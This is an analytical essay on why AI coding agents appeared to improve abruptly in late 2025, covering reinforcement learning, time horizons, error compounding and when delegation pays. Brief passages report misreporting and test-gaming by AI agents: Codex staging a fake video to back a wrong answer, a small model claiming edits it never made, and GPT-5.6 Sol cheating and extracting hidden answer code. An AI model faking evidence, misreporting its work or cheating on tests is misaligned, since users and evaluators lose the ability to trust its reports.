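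Suppose that, with the right prompt, the first year's base model could solve 20% of some set of tasks, and each year's new model could solve ten percentage points more, reaching 60% in the fifth year. Nobody knows the prompt, so users see about 15% every year. In the fifth year someone finds it, and the visible score rises from 15% to 60%. If they had found it in the first year, the score would have risen from 15% to 20%, and nobody would have called that a breakthrough. The size of the jump depends on how much ability has accumulated, and hardly at all on the cleverness of the step that exposes it. The jump also happens only once, and in the sixth year the visible score rises by just the ten points that the new base model adds.

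Instruction tuning in 2022 partly exposed ability that GPT-3 already had, since a few examples in the prompt could draw out some of it. But the clearest demonstrations that prompting can match or beat tuning used base models from 2023 and later, so we can't tell from them how much of InstructGPT's remaining advantage was new ability.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers now also use a kind of reinforcement learning that needs no human raters. The model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This has made models much better at reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new ability or makes models use existing ability more reliably.

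The usual test is to give the base model many more tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised its success rate to 60% would make a single answer 60 times as likely to be correct, but would only raise the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to almost 100%. So a model can become much more useful to someone who wants one answer, even if it solves nothing that was previously out of its reach.

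Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but fell behind them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in one case by about nine points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce, and may make it lose some of the others. Tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, did extend its range. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts.

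The evidence that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts is weaker than it first appeared. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models under the usual conditions and found statistical support for the claim in only one, by a narrow margin. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. In one case, a limit cut off 31% of the base model's attempts but only 12% of the trained model's. With a far longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion parameters did not.

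Where the loss was real, it came from 2% to 3% of the problems. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to each of these, while its success rate on other problems of the same difficulty rose several-fold. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times out of 128. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

The base model matters so much because a problem that it never solves in training provides no successful attempt to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined this with small models and artificial tasks that chain simple operations together. Some of the models could carry out every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve them.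 After modest tuning on chained examples, they occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. The same training method can therefore go from useless to powerful when the base model crosses the fairly low threshold of succeeding occasionally.

### Tasks with many steps

In agent tasks, each step depends on what the last one turned up. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up who directed the film. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions like this, with 64 attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt. The starting model solved 77. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. That is weak evidence, since six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The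 comparison with ordinary tuning on the same training questions is more convincing. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the model given ordinary tuning could not, and failed on only one that the other solved. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue about what such training adds. On four kinds of multi-step task, including programming and database queries, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual decisions were no better. When the researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version the same half-finished programming tasks, the trained version produced the better next step 47% of the time. After the researchers planted an error, that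 rose to 67%, and the trained version finished the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to take the trained model's actions. It was nearly as likely to take each one as it was to take its own. But small differences in probability multiply over a long run, so the base model was many orders of magnitude less likely than the trained one to produce the same successful run. This exaggerates the gap in ability, because the base model might still have succeeded by another route. But it shows how a model can be capable of every step in a solution and still almost never complete the whole sequence.

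The advantage also depended on giving the agent enough turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few, the advantage shrank, and the base model did better on some tasks. A short test could therefore miss an improvement that is obvious when an agent works through a long job.

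## What happened to programming agents from late 2025?

Programming agents had been on sale for months before users reported a sudden change. Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better models followed through the year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. OpenAI then released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for its agent Codex, on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

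### What users reported

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) writes that before November 2025 he did not use Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save time. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used with it whose default result was "generally the right thing". He found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did much the same for Codex. Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 4.5 quoted testers who said that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach. A year later, Willison judged that this claim had held up.

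Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, changed his mind more sharply. In October 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that agents "just don't work", and predicted a decade of agents where others were predicting a year. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his programming by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, Karpathy wrote that programming agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks".

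His October and December statements differed somewhat in scope. In October he criticised agents of all kinds, partly because they had no working memory and could not reliably operate a computer, while the switch in December concerned programming. He was already using agents for a fifth of his programming in November, so he must have found them somewhat useful by then.

Karpathy still found plenty wrong with the new models. They rarely made simple syntax errors any more, but they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch the models closely. The main benefit for him, more than speed, was being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort before or that needed knowledge he lacked.

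Karpathy's change from 20% to 80% measures how often he chose to use agents, so it fits a modest improvement in the agents as well as a huge one. Suppose a programmer gives an agent every job on which it has at least an even chance of success, and that these chances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the average chance rises from 42% to 58%, the share of jobs given to the agent rises from about 20% to about 80%. If the jobs were more alike, with a standard deviation of five points, a rise from 46% to 54% would have the same effect.

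### What the tests showed

SWE-bench Verified is a standard test for programming agents, with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and passes if its edit satisfies tests it has not seen. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. It was the first model to pass 80%, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*, which gives 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Kanchwala (2025), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

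Opus 4.5 therefore solved 18 or 19 more of the 500 problems than Sonnet 4.5, which reduced failures by about a sixth. Someone who had to step in after every failure would have done so five times for every six times before, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's account.

A broader measure showed even less of a jump. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 on Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73. But the article also mentions two improvements that such scores leave out. On a medium setting, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified while producing 76% fewer tokens. It also cost a third as much as the previous Opus. Both improvements make an agent more useful because the user waits less and pays less for the same work.

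Time horizons show a similar pattern, with more uncertainty. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged the new model to be on trend and only mildly better than GPT-5. Measured from GPT-5 alone, the gain was about seven weeks of progress at the long-run pace, though the two releases were fifteen weeks apart. Yet Willison credits this model's family with making Codex reliably useful.

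Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR gave an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit was so high because the test set contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised that number to 31 and re-estimated the horizons. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The estimate for GPT-5 rose much more, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, with an interval from about 2 to 8 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth, which would put Opus 4.5 between about 4 hours 15 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes.

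The table shows the size of the jump, calculated from the January figures. The last two columns show how many days ahead of each trend Opus 4.5 was. Negative numbers mean it was behind.

| Earlier model | Test set | Horizons in minutes | Days between releases | Against the trend since 2019 | Against the trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Old tasks | 138 → 289 | 109 | 100 | 7 |
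| GPT-5 | New tasks | 214 → 320 | 109 | 5 | −58 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Old tasks | 122 → 289 | 56 | 188 | 80 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Old tasks, new testing software | 164 → 270 | 56 | 85 | 22 |

Compared with GPT-5, Opus 4.5 was more than three months ahead of the long-run trend on the old tasks, but it had no such lead on the new ones. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 looks more like a jump, although more than half of the lead disappears when the same tasks run on different testing software. The trends since 2024 include Opus 4.5 itself, which makes its result look slightly less surprising than it should.

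The size of the jump users experienced also depended on which model they had used before. People who had stuck with Claude Code came to Opus 4.5 from Sonnet 4.5 or the older Opus 4.1, whose horizon on the old tasks was 114 minutes. They may have experienced several months of progress in a day, even though the best model on the market had improved at its usual rate. The price cut may have added to the effect by moving people from the cheaper Sonnet to the larger Opus.

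The 80% horizon barely changed. It was 26 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5. One would expect it to rise if agents became dependable in November, but it is a fragile number. It comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so a few odd failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and pull the number down. When METR altered the data for the later Opus 4.6 to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

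Users describe a sudden improvement within a few weeks, but most comparisons of test results show an ordinary step or one that came a few months early. This may be partly because the tests set well-defined problems with a clear right answer. Anthropic's testers praised Opus 4.5 for handling ambiguity without hand-holding, and Karpathy praised the new models' tenacity and coherence over long tasks. A model that interprets vague requests better will save its users a lot of correction, but it may score no higher on a test where every request is precise.

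The largest departure from the trend in these measurements came in February 2026, after Willison and Karpathy had already changed how they worked. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. In November, METR had calculated a deliberately aggressive upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April, and Opus 4.6 came close to that two months early.

### Developers who saw no break

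Not everyone noticed a change in December. In February 2026, orange_puff asked on the programmers' forum Hacker News why so many serious people had noticed a jump all at once (*What explains the recent surge in LLM coding capabilities?*). One developer, who had used AI programming tools since 2024, replied that there had been no sudden jump and that the tools had worked well enough before. The developer attributed the excitement to marketing, saying that people on Twitter had kept repeating the same talking points over the holidays, when programmers were off work and had time to worry about missing out. Another commenter thought that progress had been predictable and that the models had simply become "good enough for people to notice".

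We can't judge from a few anonymous comments how common this view was. The second comment is also compatible with what Willison and Karpathy reported, if the agents had improved steadily until they crossed a threshold of usefulness.

That threshold can be surprisingly low. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, running GPT-5 or 5.1, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not be the cause, then a plausible one, with a video that appeared to show that change introducing the bug. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser. Codex's next answer was correct. Luu concluded that the agent had still saved a huge amount of time, and used agents more and more from then on. Luu had spent a decade at a hardware company that relied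 on constant automatic testing and did not normally review code, and says that this way of working suits language models. A programmer used to reading every line might have given up on the agent.

Willison accepts part of the holiday explanation. He writes that he and many others spent December tinkering with the new tools and were ready to use them for real work by January. Christmas 2025 was also the first since Claude Code launched, so there is no earlier one to compare it with.

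The holidays can explain why so many people changed their minds at the same time, but they don't explain as well why people who had been using agents for months suddenly got better results. Willison had had access to Claude Code for nine months, and Karpathy had used agents throughout November. Still, free time might have made them better at working with agents. Neither reports retrying the same jobs on an older model in January, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from their own skill.

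### More turning points in 2026

Willison counts two further turning points in the year after Opus 4.5. He dates one to June and July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, withdrew it after three days because of US export controls, and brought it back on 1 July. He calls models "Fable class" if they can solve a problem by brute force when the user defines a goal and provides the right tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display fault in the Safari browser, it built a screenshot tool and a server to record errors. Later he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

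The other turning point came in September and October, in 3D modelling and games. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which looked like a game but played badly. A version by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was better but became dull after 90 seconds. In September, he reassured an audience that designing something fun still seemed to need a human. Then he told Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make a dull strategy game "a LOT more fun". The model spent twelve hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

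The comparison between the models isn't fair. The games were different, and Willison doesn't say whether he gave the earlier models the same instruction or twelve hours to work. Some of the apparent jump in ability from one model to the next could be due to elicitation.

He is unsure whether Fable 5.2, from November, marks another turning point. He was finishing work he had put off for years and released eight versions of his two main software projects in three weeks. METR (2026) tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results are easy to check. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. If Fable 5.2 has crossed a threshold, it is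 in building software from a clear description, and the model still can't do a good deal of other work.

Time horizons can't settle the question, because the models are now too capable for the test. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the chart reproduced by Fithian ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A small experiment suggests that the Fable class brought a real gain. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

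There is also evidence that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index that combines many tests. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). The published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data quite well. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration earlier, around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024.

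A faster pace would not by itself explain the apparent jump in December 2025. At double speed, two months would bring four months' progress, putting models only two months ahead of the old trend. Over a year, though, the same pace would make models useful for many more kinds of work. Willison's three turning points were in everyday programming problems, open-ended goals that need tools, and 3D modelling and games. Someone who does all three kinds of work could experience several apparent jumps while capability rose smoothly.

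### One task, many models

An experiment on a single task avoids some of these complications. In *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, the software developer Couch (2026) asks models in a typical harness to carry out a simple refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. To succeed, a model has to explore the project with a few tool requests, make the edit and pass the tests. Couch first ran the experiment in December 2025, then repeated it in April and September 2026 with newer models small enough to run on a laptop. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

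| Date | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Frontier models | 80–100% |
| December 2025 | Every model that ran on the laptop | 0% |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 90% |
| April 2026 | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 90% |
| September 2026 | Ornith 1.5 9B | 60% |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 80% |
| September 2026 | Three models of 2.6B to 4B | 0% |

Each of the later results comes from ten attempts, which is enough to tell a success rate of 0% from 80% but not 60% from 80%. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can never do the task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about one experiment in 18.

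Because the task stays the same, publicity, holidays and users' improving prompts cannot affect the score. If Couch's harness also stayed the same, the improvement has to come from the models. Larger models had been able to do the task all along, but someone looking only at laptop models would have seen the ability appear from nothing between December and April. A comparison of model sizes in September would also have shown a sudden jump, somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Granite's score equals that of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. As with instruction tuning, the minimum model size for the ability fell quickly as training improved.

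Couch's notes on the failures suggest that the models' underlying skills varied much less abruptly than their scores. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never used a tool and only replied with a suggestion. The 3-billion-parameter Granite made 68 tool requests, all to read files or update its plan, and usually claimed to have made the edit anyway. The smallest model, LFM, tried to search and write files but garbled its requests and kept confusing two similar file names. These three models all scored zero despite their quite different abilities. Ornith, with 9 billion parameters, made many badly broken edits but often kept testing until it had repaired them.

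A model that passes the test may still not be useful. Granite took about 13 minutes per attempt, and one failed attempt ran for nearly an hour and left the file unreadable. Couch thought the 8-billion-parameter models were too slow for regular use, even if they completed the task every time.

The experiment can't show whether Opus 4.5 was a jump, because the frontier models were already near 100% in December. Testing that would take harder tasks, repeated on successive models. METR published such a comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on six public tasks where Opus 4.5 did not always succeed. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involves using reinforcement learning to train a small language model for chat, and from 50% to 100% on one that involves recovering a small model whose internal tables have been scrambled. It rose by between 61 and 83 percentage points on three other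 tasks and stayed at 0% on the sixth.

Without those few public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from almost twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model seems to be especially good at making programs and training runs perform better. A programmer who does that kind of work may have seen a far larger improvement than a colleague whose work resembled the sixth task.

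## How can a small gain in reliability produce a large gain in usefulness?

Opus 4.5 scored only slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, yet some users found they could suddenly rely on it. This may be because real jobs are long. When a job takes many steps and one bad step can spoil the result, a slightly lower error rate per step makes the whole job much more likely to succeed.

### How errors compound

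*Step accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a model gets a single step of a longer task right. The simplest model of a long task assumes that p is the same for every step, that errors on different steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. A task with n steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the longest task that the model completes with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

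n = ln s / ln p

When errors are rare, ln p is very close to −(1 − p), so

n ≈ −ln s / (1 − p)

The length of task a model can complete is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its error rate. For even odds of success, −ln s is 0.69, so a model that errs on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability | Success on a 60-step task |
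|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 30% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 55% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 94% |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. By their formula, doubling the horizon repeatedly from one step to 32 requires step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

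However, compounding alone doesn't produce a jump. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. The horizon grows faster than that only if the error rate falls unusually fast. Usefulness can jump without such a fall, but only if something changes for the user at a particular level of reliability.

Making models bigger reduces errors slowly. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate that halving the error rate through scale alone takes about 90 times as much training compute. If that holds for each step of an agent's work, ten times the compute lets the agent complete tasks only about 43% longer. The length of tasks agents can complete has grown far faster than that, so better training methods and reasoning before answering probably account for much of the growth.

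### Carrying out a plan is hard in itself

A model can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, chooses a bad plan, or makes a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues isolated mistakes of the third kind by supplying both the knowledge and the plan. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

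The tests covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, a difference that a one-step test would mostly have missed.

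The models also became less accurate as the turns went by. Either the conversation's growing length or the model's own accumulated mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a fabricated record containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

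The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. If any error ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't matter, because the first error ends the run. In real work, a programmer or the agent itself may fix the first error, and self-conditioning makes the run harder to rescue.

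Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may start each calculation afresh because the record leaves out their earlier thinking. Deleting old turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

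Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers, while R1, its reasoning version, could handle over 100. The table gives the largest number of steps that four models completed in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce this result if every step were equally hard.

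| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

GPT-5's step accuracy was 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 99.81%, but GPT-5 could complete a task 18 times as long. The task was adding numbers, which is much simpler than programming. It has one correct procedure, and a model can add the numbers in any order, which makes a long list easier than a task where each step depends on the previous result.

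### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps of equal size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring length in minutes of human work, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

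As before, t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon, which now acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Judged by eye, this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, and it needs only one number to be estimated for each model instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon; for the best model of early 2025, it was a quarter. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, so users who need 99% reliability would find agents useful for those tasks years later than users who can accept 50%.

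Human success rates in METR's data already seemed not to fit a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that adds a second number, k, to the curve:

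P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the original half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on ten-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but cuts the 99% horizon from about four minutes to about 16 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k = 0.6 and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so nobody really knows how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 99%.

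A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate fall over time even if the agent doesn't become steadier as it works. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Although the failure rate for each task is constant, the overall rate drops from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

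Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's and Ord's can never rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's older data, the failure rate appeared to rise during tasks for each of the five strongest models. In the newer data, whether it appeared to rise depended on which tasks and attempts Zhao included.

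Even that reanalysis assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same kind. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain went on to 48. With a second model and longer chains, the success rate on the steps shared by the short and long versions fell by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

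A model's step accuracy depends partly on how long the whole task is. A developer can therefore help a model complete longer tasks by making it better at handling long inputs, without raising its score on short tasks.

### Repairs and bottlenecks

Programming agents can also run tests and fix what they broke. Let e be the chance of an error on each step, and r the chance that the agent notices the error and repairs it before it does any harm. The effective error rate is

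e × (1 − r)

and an n-step task succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. The table shows an agent that errs on 2% of steps.

| Errors repaired | Effective error rate | Steps completed with 50% probability | Success on a 60-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 34 | 30% |
| 50% | 1% | 69 | 55% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 346 | 89% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 693 | 94% |

The agent makes the same number of mistakes in every row. Repairing 95% of them instead of 90% halves the number that remain, which doubles the feasible length. An agent can therefore become dependable without getting any better at individual steps. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mainly helps agents recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an older and a newer model, and likewise found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it.

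An agent can fix an error only if something reveals it. A failed test produces an error message, but a wrong figure in a report doesn't. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear.

Repeated revision can do harm if the verifier that checks the answers is bad. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system that releases an AI's answer to a hard question if a verifier's confidence is high enough, and otherwise asks for a revision or passes the question to a human expert. At a confidence threshold of 0.90, allowing a second round raised the share of questions the AI handled from 32% to 63%. The error rate among released answers rose from 13.5% to 14.4%, but because the system released about twice as many answers, the number of wrong ones more than doubled. Requiring full confidence kept the error rate at 1.5% over ten rounds.

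The formula pⁿ is also misleading when one step is much harder than the others. If a task has 59 routine steps and one that the agent gets right only 20% of the time, cutting the routine error rate from 1.5% to 0.5% raises overall success from 8% to 15%. Even perfect routine work would raise it only to 20%. If a new model then gets the hard step right 90% of the time, overall success jumps from 15% to 67% because of a gain in one particular ability, not because of compounding.

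METR's data contain signs of such bottlenecks. Zhao cites an analysis which found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that a model can't do, rather than from random slips that it might avoid on another try.

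### When delegation starts to pay

A simple rule gives the usefulness threshold. Consider a task that takes H minutes by hand. Prompting an agent and checking its work takes c minutes, and the user redoes every failure by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the average time is

c + (1 − q)H

This is less than H when q is greater than c/H. In a hypothetical 60-step task with H = 60 and c = 30, the agent has to succeed more than half the time.

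| Error per step | Success rate | Average minutes with the agent | Minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 40% | 66 | 60 |
| 1.15% | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 46 | 60 |
| 0% | 100% | 30 | 60 |

With a one-percentage-point increase in step accuracy, the user saves 14 minutes by using the agent instead of losing six. Even a perfect agent would only double the user's speed, because prompting and checking would still take half an hour.

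OpenAI made a similar calculation for GDPval, a set of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) considers an expert who reviews the model's output, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the job by hand if it still falls short. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast by this method, and that review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even with a flawless model.

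Users also tend to check less as errors become rarer, and at some point checking stops being worthwhile. In Lijo's model, that happens when the share of faulty drafts falls below

time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − time to repair one)

Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/590, or 0.85%, of drafts are faulty. As the share of faulty drafts falls toward that threshold, the best amount of checking declines gradually, from about 12 minutes per draft at 10% to less than one minute at 1%.

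Lijo then tested how an AI reviewer would behave when told how often another model's drafts were wrong. The reviewer either checked the figures or didn't, rather than cutting back gradually. It switched near the error rate at which, given the costs in its prompt, checking and not checking would cost the same. If people behave similarly, a small improvement in an agent could lead them to drop most of their supervision at once. However, the experiment involved only one AI model and no people.

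Some of the time saved this way may not be a real gain. When Lijo also told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.85%, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few of the programmers who relaxed their supervision in December 2025 can have done that much checking within weeks, so some may have felt a larger improvement than they got.

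### Why many tasks can cross the line together

If the model's error rate is 1.5%, a programmer whose week consists of 20 jobs like the one in the table would do them all by hand. At 0.5%, the same programmer would give all 20 to the model and save nearly five hours. If thousands of programmers have similar jobs and use the same model, they will all notice the improvement at about the same time.

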